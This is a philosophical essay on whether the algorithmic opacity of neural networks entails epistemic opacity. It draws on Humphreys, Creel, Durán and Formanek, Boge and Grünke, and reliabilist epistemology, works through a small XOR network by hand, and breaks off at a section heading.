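# Does algorithmic opacity in neural networks entail epistemic opacity?

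## What it means to call a neural network opaque

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. An automatic procedure called training, not a programmer, sets the weights by running through examples and repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the errors.

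People call a neural network opaque, or a black box, when they can see its input and output but cannot tell why the input produced that output. The complaint often comes from people who use such networks in their work. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register 600 million particle collisions each second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists there considered using deep networks, which have many hidden layers, for some of the sorting. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, reports that nobody could reconstruct why such an algorithm kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare".

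"Opaque" has two meanings here. Algorithmic opacity is a property of a system, namely that people cannot follow its path from input to output, even with full access to it. Epistemic opacity is a gap in somebody's knowledge. The term comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, where *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines it, roughly, as not knowing everything relevant about a process. The question is whether people's inability to follow a network implies, by itself, that they lack knowledge, and if so, knowledge of what.

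### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has one hidden layer of two units, h1 and h2, and a single output, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = v1·h1 + v2·h2

The expression max(0, …) means "this number, or zero if the number is negative". Each hidden unit has one weight of 1 and one of −1 on its inputs, and v1 and v2 are the weights on the way out, which makes six weights in all. With v1 = v2 = 1 the four possible inputs give these results:

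| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the network computes whether exactly one input is on. Its hidden units are easy to read. Unit h1 is positive when the first input is on and the second is off, and h2 is positive when the second is on and the first is off. The network also needs its hidden layer. Without it, the network could compute only y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and no values of w1, w2 and b fit all four rows. The first row requires b = 0, and the two middle rows then require w1 = w2 = 1, which makes the output for the last row 2 instead of 0.

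Training can correct a wrong weight. If v1 is set to 0.5 and the other weights stay the same, the input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The output y is then 0.5, which is too low because the target is 1. A common measure of the error, or loss, is ½(y − target)², which equals 0.125. The slope of the loss with respect to v1 is (y − target)·h1, or −0.5, so raising v1 lowers the loss. The update rule multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, v1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55, which raises the output to 0.55 and lowers the loss to about 0.101.

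Each repetition of the step shrinks the gap between v1 and 1 by a tenth, so v1 has passed 0.95 after 22 steps. The input (0, 1) would have left v1 unchanged, because h1 is zero for that input, which makes the slope zero too.

People chose the rule, the learning rate, the example and the target, but no one chose 0.55. In the literature, a network has inference opacity if experts cannot say why it gives a particular output for a given input, and training opacity if they cannot say how the training data and the update rule led to its weights. Larger networks can have both kinds of opacity, but the hand-worked network has neither, because one line of arithmetic fully explains the new weight, even though no one chose it, and another explains the new output.

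The share of the work that nobody designed grows with a network's size. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes up a remark from Humphreys's later writings that people build the hardware, the software and the general layout of a network, while the computer constructs the details of its internal representations. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. In the older approach, a psychiatrist helps to choose measurements that mean something in the field, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, and the program makes predictions from those. A network that works directly from the pixels forms its own intermediate quantities, and nobody can be sure how they arose or whether they correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise.

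Current networks are very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the Chinese company's language model of that name, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. When the model came out in July 2026, Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, meaning the largest whose weights anyone may download (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). The larger version of V4, a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights. Neither model uses all its weights at once. For each token, a word or piece of a word, Kimi K3 activates about 104 billion. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 3,300 years to work through a single token. Training is even harder to retrace, because each update starts from the weights left by earlier ones, so even the order of the examples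 can affect the result.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

A system can be opaque for reasons other than its size. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Its example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a black box to outsiders because a company owns it, though its documentation suggests that the model is not especially complex.

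Kimi K3 is close to the reverse case. Its maker has released the weights, so outsiders can inspect the computation, and a graduate student in machine learning knows what each multiplication does. Still, no one can follow the computation. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between the way machine learning works, by optimising a huge number of quantities at once, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

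Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and writes only about the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. The entailment question concerns algorithmic opacity in this same restricted sense. A court order can end secrecy, and a few years of study can end a lack of skill, so neither could support a conclusion about what humans are able to know, though complexity might.

It still matters to whom a system is opaque. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), a paper on privacy and the explanation of automated decisions, argues that discussions of the black box have neglected both this question and the extent of the opacity. A system may be opaque to its user but clear to its programmer, or opaque to both but understandable to an expert analyst. The paper focuses mainly on cases where even the expert's best efforts cannot remove the opacity. Its examples are questions about data, such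 as whether anyone could identify the people in an anonymous dataset. Some of that difficulty has little to do with algorithms, since identifying people in a dataset depends partly on what other data exist to compare it with.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel also asks what people cannot see when a computer system is opaque. A system has an algorithm, code and runs, and each can be clear while the others are obscure. The algorithm is the abstract procedure the system carries out. The code is the particular text in which programmers have written that procedure. A run is an occasion on which a machine executes the code on actual data.

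Creel's cases come from ordinary scientific software. Programmers add "kludges" to large climate models, local fixes made because they work and not for any theoretical reason, until it becomes hard to say what procedure the whole model follows. Cosmologists, by contrast, knew exactly which function they wanted two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, to compute, but nobody in the field noticed coding errors until they compared the two sets of results. A run can also go wrong when the algorithm and code are sound. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program.

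For the hand-worked network, all three are plain. The algorithm is "exactly one input is on", the code is three short formulas, and a run is one row of the table. A large trained network is harder to understand, partly because "the algorithm" becomes ambiguous. Creel points out that there are at least two: the learning algorithm, an update rule that any textbook explains, and the procedure that the finished network carries out, which training produced and nobody wrote. With the weights and an input, an analyst can trace the response of every unit in a smaller network and predict its output, but still does not understand the learned procedure well enough to say how much each unit contributed, or why a second network would sort the same pictures differently.

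Creel also argues that speed does not make a computation opaque. This corrects a common description, used by Humphreys, of computations as too fast and too complex for people to follow. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can examine it afterwards. Length is a real obstacle, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. But a person who finished the check might still not understand how the steps work together to produce the result.

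A huge number of weights can make a network's computation too long to check by hand, but it is not enough by itself to make what the network computes impossible to understand. A network that added up the outputs of 467 billion copies of the hand-worked network, each with its own pair of inputs, would have about as many weights as Kimi K3. No one could check every multiplication, yet anyone who has read the table above would know that the network computes the number of pairs with exactly one input on. Engineers would have built this network rather than trained it, so it is not evidence about real ones.

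### Humphreys's two definitions

Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, credits Humphreys with coining the term "epistemic opacity". He was thinking about computer simulations and what happens to the theory of knowledge when machines carry out part of science. In 2004 he described a simulation as opaque because most of its steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder). His later paper gives a more careful definition, with a weaker and a stronger version.

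In the weaker sense, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is unknown to X at t. In the stronger sense, a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements at any time.

A process meets the weaker condition if there is just one relevant element that a person doesn't know, so most people's refrigerators are opaque to them. Humphreys notes that one could also define partial and full opacity, but leaves that to the reader. Opacity in this sense is also relative to a person and a time, so a claim that a network is epistemically opaque is incomplete without both. For example, the hand-worked network was opaque to people before they saw its formulas, but not afterward.

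The stronger condition doesn't depend on a particular time, but it is still relative to a person, or at least a kind of person. A mind that lived longer or worked faster might take in what no human ever could. Humphreys argues from human limits that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. He also writes that if someone found an exact formula for equations that scientists can now solve only by brute computation, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. This seems to conflict with the idea that human nature makes the opacity permanent. The two claims are probably compatible, because the formula wouldn't enable anyone to survey the old computation, but would let scientists do without it. If so, "essential" describes a particular route to a result, and leaves open whether another route would suit people better.

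Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "epistemically relevant". Humphreys does not define it, and says only that what counts as relevant "will depend upon the kind of process involved". His examples show how much room this leaves for disagreement. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know anything about what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

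Whether the entailment holds depends largely on how one fills in the phrase. If every step is relevant, then any computation too long to check is epistemically opaque, and the entailment holds almost by definition. Creel reads Humphreys more or less this way, treating the 2004 and the later definitions as equivalent because Humphreys continues to describe transparency as a walk through the process step by step. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder also quote, instead calls climate models opaque to the extent that modellers do not fully understand which features account for their successes and failures. There might be few such features. The network of 467 billion copies has perhaps two: the design of the small unit and the fact that the outputs are added together. That network would be transparent on Winsberg's standard but opaque on the step-by-step standard. The later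 definition, as written, is compatible with both standards.

### The entailment claim and its three readings

The entailment claim is that an algorithmically opaque neural network must also be epistemically opaque. This is stronger than claiming that the two kinds of opacity usually occur together. A single network that is algorithmically but not epistemically opaque would refute it, and no number of networks with both kinds would be enough to establish it. What would count as a counterexample depends on what people are supposed not to know when a network is epistemically opaque.

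Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, finds two interpretations of epistemic opacity in the literature. One concerns the algorithm as a method whose behaviour people cannot account for, and the other concerns people's limited ability to say anything meaningful about its output. Durán treats both as ways of lacking justification for believing the output. That may be reasonable for his purposes, but it merges understanding a network with being justified in believing its output. A person might have no idea how a network works and still have excellent grounds for believing what it produces. It is safer to begin with three separate claims.

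On the process reading, the entailment claim is that if a network is algorithmically opaque, people now lack knowledge of its workings. The claim would be false if an engineer could today give a correct account of everything that matters in how one such network reaches its outputs. The account would not have to mention every multiplication, just as the account of the 467 billion copies does not. A defender might reply that a network with such a good account was never algorithmically opaque, because a person who grasps the pattern can follow the path. But if "follow" already means "understand", this reply makes the claim trivial, since it is then only the claim that people do not understand what they cannot understand.

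The in-principle reading drops the reference to the present and says that people can never know the workings of an algorithmically opaque network. Suppose that nobody today can say how some network tells harmless moles from cancerous ones, and that in 2031 a research group works it out in full, though the computation is still far too long for anyone to check by hand. That would refute the in-principle reading, since whatever humans have done is possible for humans, but it would not refute the process reading as a claim about 2026. Failure to explain the network would be much weaker evidence for the in-principle reading, because even after fifty years people might only have missed the right method. Anyone who holds that reading therefore needs an argument from human nature rather than from the record so far. A counterexample to the process reading would also refute the in-principle reading,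 because if people know a network's workings now, it is false that they can never know them.

On the results reading, people lack knowledge about the world, in that they cannot know whether the outputs of an algorithmically opaque network are true. Without qualification, this claim is easy to refute. If a network that nobody understands returns 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers and know that the answer is right. A defender can reply, with some justification, that the knowledge came from the multiplication and that the network only suggested the answer. The interesting cases are therefore outputs that people have not checked, or cannot check, independently of the network. One example is a decision by the software at the Large Hadron Collider to discard a collision, since the data are then gone.

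Neither the process reading nor the in-principle reading settles those cases. Even if nobody knows how a network works, it follows that nobody knows whether its output is true only if knowing a result requires knowing how it came about. That premise has some appeal, but people have long acted as if it were false. Crooked Timber points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by drawing large numbers of random samples, even though those simulations were inscrutable in practice. The physicists may, however, have been relying on results they did not strictly know.

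## The case that opacity puts a network beyond human knowledge

Defenders of the results reading have to explain why knowing a result should require knowing how it came about. They usually begin with how computers changed the place of people in science. Philosophers had long assumed that human beings carry out science and possess the knowledge it yields. Locke wrote about human understanding, Berkeley about human knowledge, and most twentieth-century philosophers of science about human observers or communities of human scientists. Humphreys argued that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

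He called the resulting problem the anthropocentric predicament: people now have to understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Scientists have always represented the world through theories and models. They used to fit these only to human minds, but they also have to fit a simulation to the computer that runs it.

No one can examine and justify every step behind a simulation's output, and Humphreys thinks that no group can either. The claim about groups matters because large teams already produce results that no single member fully understands. But in an ordinary team someone has checked each part, while nobody has looked at most of the steps in a long computation. Even looking at every step might not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain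 of computer tape" and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. A complete printout of a network's weights and unit outputs would be similarly hard to interpret.

Humphreys was not sceptical about the results of these computations. He wrote that there now exist "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and a source is hardly an authority if nobody can learn from it. In a 2004 passage reproduced in the lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he had concluded that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science, and that the prospects for replacing it were "not hopeless". He also allowed that finding an exact formula would remove the opacity. His position supports the process reading for most simulations and, as far as checking every step goes, the in-principle reading. The results reading needs a further premise.

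Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, rejected even the claim about human limits and blamed the opacity of simulations on poor software engineering. If modellers divided their programs into well-designed modules, people could find and correct errors without holding the whole program in mind. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, replied that good engineering creates opacity too, since programmers build modules so that other people need not look inside them. In any case, Newman's remedy offers little help with a trained network, because programmers don't write its weights and so can't divide them into modules the way they divide a program.

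### The argument from surveyability

Durán and Formanek turned Humphreys's definition into an explicit argument that people have no justification for believing computed results. They did so in order to answer it, but it is also a clear statement of the case for the results reading:

1. The epistemically relevant elements of a computation are the steps of a justification for its result.
2. A person has a justification for believing the result only if that person can access and survey all of those steps.
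3. No human being can access and survey all the steps of a large computation.
4. So no human being has a justification for believing the result of a large computation.

Most accounts of knowledge require justification, so nobody would know such results either. The argument applies to every large computation, including trained networks.

Durán and Formanek compare the worry about opacity to an old worry about infinity. Mathematicians believe that every composite number has a prime factorisation, though no one can check them all. They rely instead on methods such as induction, and a sceptic can ask what justifies those methods. The comparison may help the sceptic about computers, because a mathematician can at least read a proof by induction from start to finish.

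Durán and Formanek reason that the elements of a computation are steps of a justification because a process with epistemically relevant elements must work like an argument, with premises that support a conclusion, and not just be a series of physical events. This fits a simulation fairly well. Its designers start from equations they have reason to believe, and each step follows from earlier ones, so the run resembles a very long derivation.

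The argument that a computation is too long for anyone to check applies poorly to a trained network. Someone who checked every multiplication in an image classifier would know that the network outputs "cat", but would still have no reason to believe that the picture shows one. A sceptic may think this makes things worse, since the computation then contains no justification to survey. But it also suggests that the justification, if there is one, lies elsewhere, for example in the network's record on pictures people have already labelled, in which case the length of the computation doesn't matter.

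The claim that nobody can survey a large computation also needs qualifying. For Durán and Formanek, a justification is surveyable if it is finite and a person can check it with limited human time and mental capacity. They take the notion from debates about mathematical proofs, such as the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. What counts as one step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, may treat its output as one step. To a person who knows the hardware this well, a program that prints "hello world" is not opaque, even in machine code. A reader who knows the table for the hand-worked network can likewise take in 467 billion copies of it in a few steps. So a trained network may be unsurveyable only until someone finds similar shortcuts in it.

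The argument depends mostly on the requirement that a justified believer be able to access and survey every step. Durán and Formanek call this the core assumption and reject it in favour of computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable computational process can justify belief in its output. Even without that alternative, the requirement looks too strict, because people know by looking that it is raining even though they can't survey the processing in their own visual system.

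A sceptic could restrict the requirement to calculation and inference, but pocket calculators would still be a problem. Most people would accept that they can learn the product of two seven-digit numbers from a calculator without surveying anything. The sceptic can answer that they could have done the multiplication by hand, whereas no one could work through a large simulation that way. That difference is real, but a check that nobody carries out adds nothing to anyone's evidence, and it is hard to see why the mere possibility of checking should decide whether someone knows the answer.

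Reliance on other people raises the same difficulty. In the post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) points out that neither the users nor the engineers of a large language model can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards. Kenny Easwaran commented that people depend on human experts in much the same way, and Schliesser agreed. If so, the surveyability requirement would rule out most of what patients learn from doctors.

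Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, saw a difference in that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy produced some outcome, but as far as anyone knows, no auditor could do the same for a language model. This matters most when something goes wrong. Investigators can often reconstruct an air crash from the wreckage and the flight recorders, but Schliesser worries that they will be unable to trace a model's error to its cause inside the model. That is a good reason to accept the process reading for today's language models. It doesn't justify the surveyability requirement, since a doctor who cannot say how she recognised a rash can still tell her patient what it is.

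### More paths than anyone could test

People who give up on surveying a computation will probably test it instead. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that nobody can test most scientific software enough. Each instruction of the form "if this is true, do that" creates a branch, which can double the number of paths through the program. They assume one branch for every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program has 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing one path a second would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe, which is roughly 10^17 seconds.

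A thousand lines is very short for scientific software, which usually exceeds 50,000. Symons and Horner put the practical limit for complete testing at about 300 lines. (They give such a program about 10^8 paths. The correct figure, 2^30, is about ten times higher, but nothing in the argument depends on it.)

The same way of counting applies to many neural networks. A unit that computes max(0, …) also branches, because it either passes its total on or outputs zero. The two hidden units of the hand-worked network could in principle be on or off in four combinations, but only three occur. A layer of 100 such units with at least 100 inputs can have as many as 2^100 combinations, the same as the number of paths through the 1,000-line program.

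Untested paths matter more because software often contains errors. Symons and Horner cite Hatton's study of about 15 scientific packages, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to at most one significant digit. If the software that controls a nuclear reactor's coolant were that imprecise, a reading of 500 degrees could be off by 100.

Symons and Horner also deny that ordinary statistics can fill the gap, because they say random variables allow no branching. This seems mistaken. Suppose testers draw inputs at random from the cases the program will actually handle. Each output is either right or wrong, so the testers can estimate the error rate whether the program has two paths or 10^30. If 300 such inputs all give correct outputs, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

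This method requires some independent way to tell which outputs are correct, and its estimate no longer holds if the program starts to receive different cases. A low error rate also doesn't show where the remaining errors are. Symons and Horner say that engineers have to test every path in a heart pacemaker's software, because one bad path could kill, and typical pacemaker software has few paths by design. Their argument therefore supports a modest version of the results reading, on which people often cannot know that a large program or network will never fail. It doesn't show that people cannot know a particular output to be true. Durán and Formanek count Symons and Horner among those who think that people can trust software they cannot fully test.

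### How a network learns and what it learns

The arguments so far apply to a climate model as much as to a neural network. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke ask what is different about networks by comparing them with simulations at ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The ATLAS simulation has about a million lines of code, and no one will ever read all of it. But physicists based each part on a physical model. They also annotated the code (one body of 250,000 lines has about 70,000 lines of commentary), and they test the parts both separately and together. Boge and Grünke conclude that the simulation's opacity comes from complexity and that physicists have overcome much of that opacity.

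They think that a network's automatic training itself adds to its opacity. People may not know how the network learned, which Boge has since called how-opacity and which is roughly training opacity. People may also not know what it learned, which Boge has called what-opacity. This roughly concerns the features of the data that a network relies on to succeed.

A network that physicists have used to sort collisions illustrates how-opacity. It has five hidden layers of 300 units each, so there are 300^5, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through them. Training may run through the data tens of thousands of times without human intervention, and the final weights do not show which steps led to them. This supports the process reading, at least for training.

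It gives little support to the in-principle reading, however, because every update follows a written rule. Boge and Grünke say that nobody can simply check the records of what happened, but engineers can keep such records by saving the weights during training. These records would preserve the network's history, although they would not by themselves be an explanation.

The case for what-opacity draws on an experiment by Baldi and colleagues, which Boge and Grünke describe. The physicists simulated two kinds of collision that leave the same debris, one involving a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson and the other only known particles. A program had to tell them apart. Its input could be low-level features, such as the momentum of each piece of debris, or high-level features, such as the mass of a short-lived particle. Physicists calculate the high-level features from the debris with formulas they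 understand.

After training on 2.6 million examples, deep networks given only the low-level features did better than networks with a single hidden layer given both the low-level and high-level features. Adding the high-level features improved the deep networks only slightly. The deep networks had apparently extracted from the raw measurements most of what the physicists' formulas would have provided, and perhaps something more, but in a form that nobody could read from the weights.

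In some cases people can find out what a network relies on. Chang and colleagues trained one to detect a hypothetical new particle, then removed all information about one physical quantity at a time from the data and measured how far performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing the mass reduced the network to guessing. For another version, the network still had some success until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which debris flies out. This method directly addresses what-opacity, and the result is a counterexample to any claim that it is permanent. Boge and Grünke reply, fairly, that the researchers had simulated the particle themselves and so knew which quantities to try. With real data and no theory to guide them, physicists might never think of the right quantities.

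What-opacity therefore supports the process reading in cases where nobody has yet identified the features. It is less clear that it prevents people from understanding the phenomena a network is about. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, for example, physicists already understood the simulated particle before they knew how the network detected it. But this example covers only cases where people have some source of understanding other than the network.

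### Opacity that does not depend on the person

The in-principle reading is correct only if there is an obstacle that more time and effort would not remove. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) claims to have found one in simulations and machine learning. He argues that some of their opacity does not arise from the limitations of the people involved, does not change when those limitations do, and cannot be explained by them. He calls such opacity agent-neutral or agent-independent.

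The number of paths through a program might be an example, since it depends on the software and not on the tester. A tester a billion times faster than the one Symons and Horner imagine would still need 10,000 times the age of the universe to test every path through their 1,000-line program.

But an obstacle can have its source in an object and still be an obstacle only for some people. A shelf's height is a fact about the shelf, but whether the shelf is out of reach depends on who is reaching. Similarly, only a tester of unlimited speed could check 10^30 paths. *Opacity thought through* accounts for both the object and the knower by treating opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, measured by how difficult humans find it. Alvarado may well be right that Humphreys's definition explains too little about where opacity comes from, but it doesn't follow that any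 opacity is independent of the knower.

Boge and Grünke extend Humphreys's definitions, which concern a single agent, to opacity for everyone. Let K(X, i, t) mean that agent X knows a piece of information i about a process at time t, and let R(i, X, t) mean that i is then epistemically relevant to X. Leaving out a clause about the agent's nature, a process is fundamentally opaque if:

∀X ∀t ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)]

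The formula means that every agent at every time lacks some relevant piece of information. Without the opening ∀X, it is their version of essential opacity.

Both formulas are weaker than the idea behind them. Humphreys required that X could not know everything relevant, whereas these formulas require only that X never does. A network that nobody ever studied would count as fundamentally opaque, even if a week's work would have explained it. Boge and Grünke replace "cannot" with "never" because whatever is impossible never happens. But something that never happens may still be possible, and the in-principle reading depends on that distinction.

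Boge and Grünke's test for fundamental opacity avoids this problem. It requires only a modest version of the intellect Laplace imagined in 1814, to which nothing would be uncertain. The being in their test knows a program and its starting values and computes far faster than any human. It could follow every step of a network's training and use, so neither process is fundamentally opaque.

A defender of the in-principle reading can accept this result, because the reading is only about people. But Boge and Grünke think the being differs from people only in degree, and that people can narrow the gap by dividing up the work and using tools they understand. Even a being that calculated every step, though, might end up with Weinberg's mountain of tape and still not see what the network was doing. Boge and Grünke acknowledge that calculating is not the same as understanding, but expect the being's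 powers to give it an excellent basis for understanding.

Boge and Grünke suggest one candidate for fundamental opacity. Suppose that physicists apply a trained network to data from some future collider, and it flags a group of collisions that no theory predicts. The physicists would want to know what physical mechanism produced them. No known procedure leads from the network's output to a theory of that mechanism, and Boge and Grünke suspect that even Laplace's demon might be unable to work one out. They call this model-opacity and say that they are speculating when they suggest it is fundamental.

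Even if Boge and Grünke are right, model-opacity is a gap in people's knowledge of nature, and it could remain after someone had explained every unit in the network. It therefore cannot establish the in-principle reading, which concerns the network's own workings. Such gaps also arise without neural networks. When physicists discovered the muon in cosmic rays in the 1930s, no theory called for such a particle, so they had data without an explanation, as scientists often do. Boge and Grünke themselves hold that every kind of opacity they identify is continuous with opacity in science done without computers.

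### What data might reveal later

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) uses "deep opacity" to mean opacity that even experts could never remove. He distinguishes it from standard opacity, where the experts do not know what a system does. He adds that standard opacity concerns what experts can know even after research. This comes close to the in-principle reading, but he does little to show that research must fail.

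Müller's argument for deep opacity is that an analyst can find out what a particular method extracts from a particular dataset, but not what later methods or more data might reveal. For example, a person's nationality usually reveals little, but a rare one may be enough to identify them. Organisations have often released data they considered anonymous, only for someone to find a clever way to identify the people in it. Müller concludes that nobody can guarantee anonymity, and that people cannot give informed consent to the use of their data because they cannot know what they are consenting to.

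As it stands, the argument is about data, not networks, so it does not support any reading of the entailment claim. A defender could extend it by saying that nobody can list everything a network's weights might one day reveal or do. That is probably true, but someone can know how a thing works without knowing everything that might follow from it. Chemists, for example, know the structure of aspirin and a good deal about how it works, though they cannot list every effect it might have in combination with drugs that nobody has invented.

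The argument also proves too much about data. Müller himself describes differential privacy, a technique that limits what any method can reveal, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to pick "yes" or "no" at random. If a share p of them have shoplifted, the expected share of "yes" answers is p/2 + 1/4, so a result of 40% suggests that p is about 30%.

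The survey reveals much less about any one person. A shoplifter says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so a single answer can change the odds that this person has shoplifted by at most a factor of three. That limit holds whatever other data an analyst has, as long as the tosses stay secret. People can therefore sometimes know in advance how much anyone could learn from their data with any future method. Müller accepts that such techniques could avoid deep opacity, but thinks that relying on them would require massive changes in how data scientists work.

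## The case that reliability is enough for knowledge

The results reading depends on the premise that nobody can know a result without knowing how it came about. Reliabilists reject that premise. They hold that a belief is justified if the person formed it by a method that usually leads to true beliefs, and people can use such a method without being able to say how it works. If reliabilists are right, a network that nobody understands could still give people knowledge, as long as its outputs are right often enough.

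### Goldman's process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out this theory in 1979. Philosophers generally agreed that knowledge requires at least a true and justified belief, and Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Suppose Arthur has seen on the departures board that his train is late, but believes it only because he hopes to miss a meeting. His belief is wishful thinking even though he has good evidence for it.

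The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Goldman noticed that the processes people regard as justifying beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. He proposed that a belief's justification consists in its having been produced by a reliable process. Such a process may sometimes fail, and Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

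This condition does not require S to know that m is reliable, and many critics think it should. Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet it hardly seems justified. Someone who believes whatever diagnosis an unfamiliar website gives for a mole is in a similar position, even if the network behind the site is reliable.

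Some reliabilists respond by adding a further condition, and others try to explain the intuition away. But even if BonJour is right, the example gives the results reading little support. If Norman had checked 50 of his hunches against the newspapers and found them all correct, most of the worry would disappear, even though he still wouldn't know how his clairvoyance worked.

### Computational reliabilism

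Durán and Formanek answer the argument from surveyability with computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's condition to computers. In their version, p is a claim about the results of a simulation and m is a reliable simulation.

However, Durán and Formanek think that Goldman's theory cannot explain why scientists take so much trouble to test their simulations. They therefore say that a person who believes a simulation's result does not have to justify the computation, but a researcher who checks that the simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons for trusting the method of checking. For example, a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random arrangement of households. If the program's random numbers are not random, nobody should trust the results, so someone needs a reason to trust the random number generator.

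Checks tend to be much simpler than the computation they test. For example, a weather forecast may take trillions of steps, but we can find out in one step whether it rained. This difference is probably the best defence of demanding reasons for the checks and not for the computation, which may otherwise seem arbitrary.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy in two ways, once with individual people and once with whole populations linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, although 5–10% more of the population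 was infected in the second. The agreement suggests that the timing doesn't depend on details specific to either model. But both models started from the same conditions, so a mistake there could have distorted both results.

The third source is the record of success and failure of programming techniques. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. It matters more in fields such as climate science, where validation data are scarce.

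Validation is much easier to apply to a trained network than verification, which is hard because an image classifier, for example, is not meant to solve any equations that describe cats.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three broad types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is the scientific knowledge built into a system through its concepts and its makers' expertise. The third is scrutiny by others, through replication, debate and comparison with what scientists already accept. For instance, when a system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The debate helped establish which patients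 the suggestion was sound for.

Durán introduces the second and third types because he thinks accuracy is not enough. His main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán describes as roughly 95% accuracy. The score actually means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the pictures. Durán argues that the outputs still don't justify any belief about who is a criminal, because the network has no connection to any research on crime.

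He is surely right about the outputs, but there is a simpler explanation. The labels recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the police, not who had committed a crime. The two sets of photographs may also have differed in ways unrelated to faces, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting and clothing. The test therefore measured how well the network sorted those photographs, but Wu and Zhang drew a conclusion about something else. On this view, a reliabilist can reject their conclusion without requiring networks to contain accepted scientific concepts, which would be difficult for a network that forms its own.

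A bigger problem is that nobody has said how to combine the indicators. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge that the account can't be used to determine when a model is reliable, or for which cases. They leave this to be worked out for each application.

### What 200 errors in 10,000 cases show

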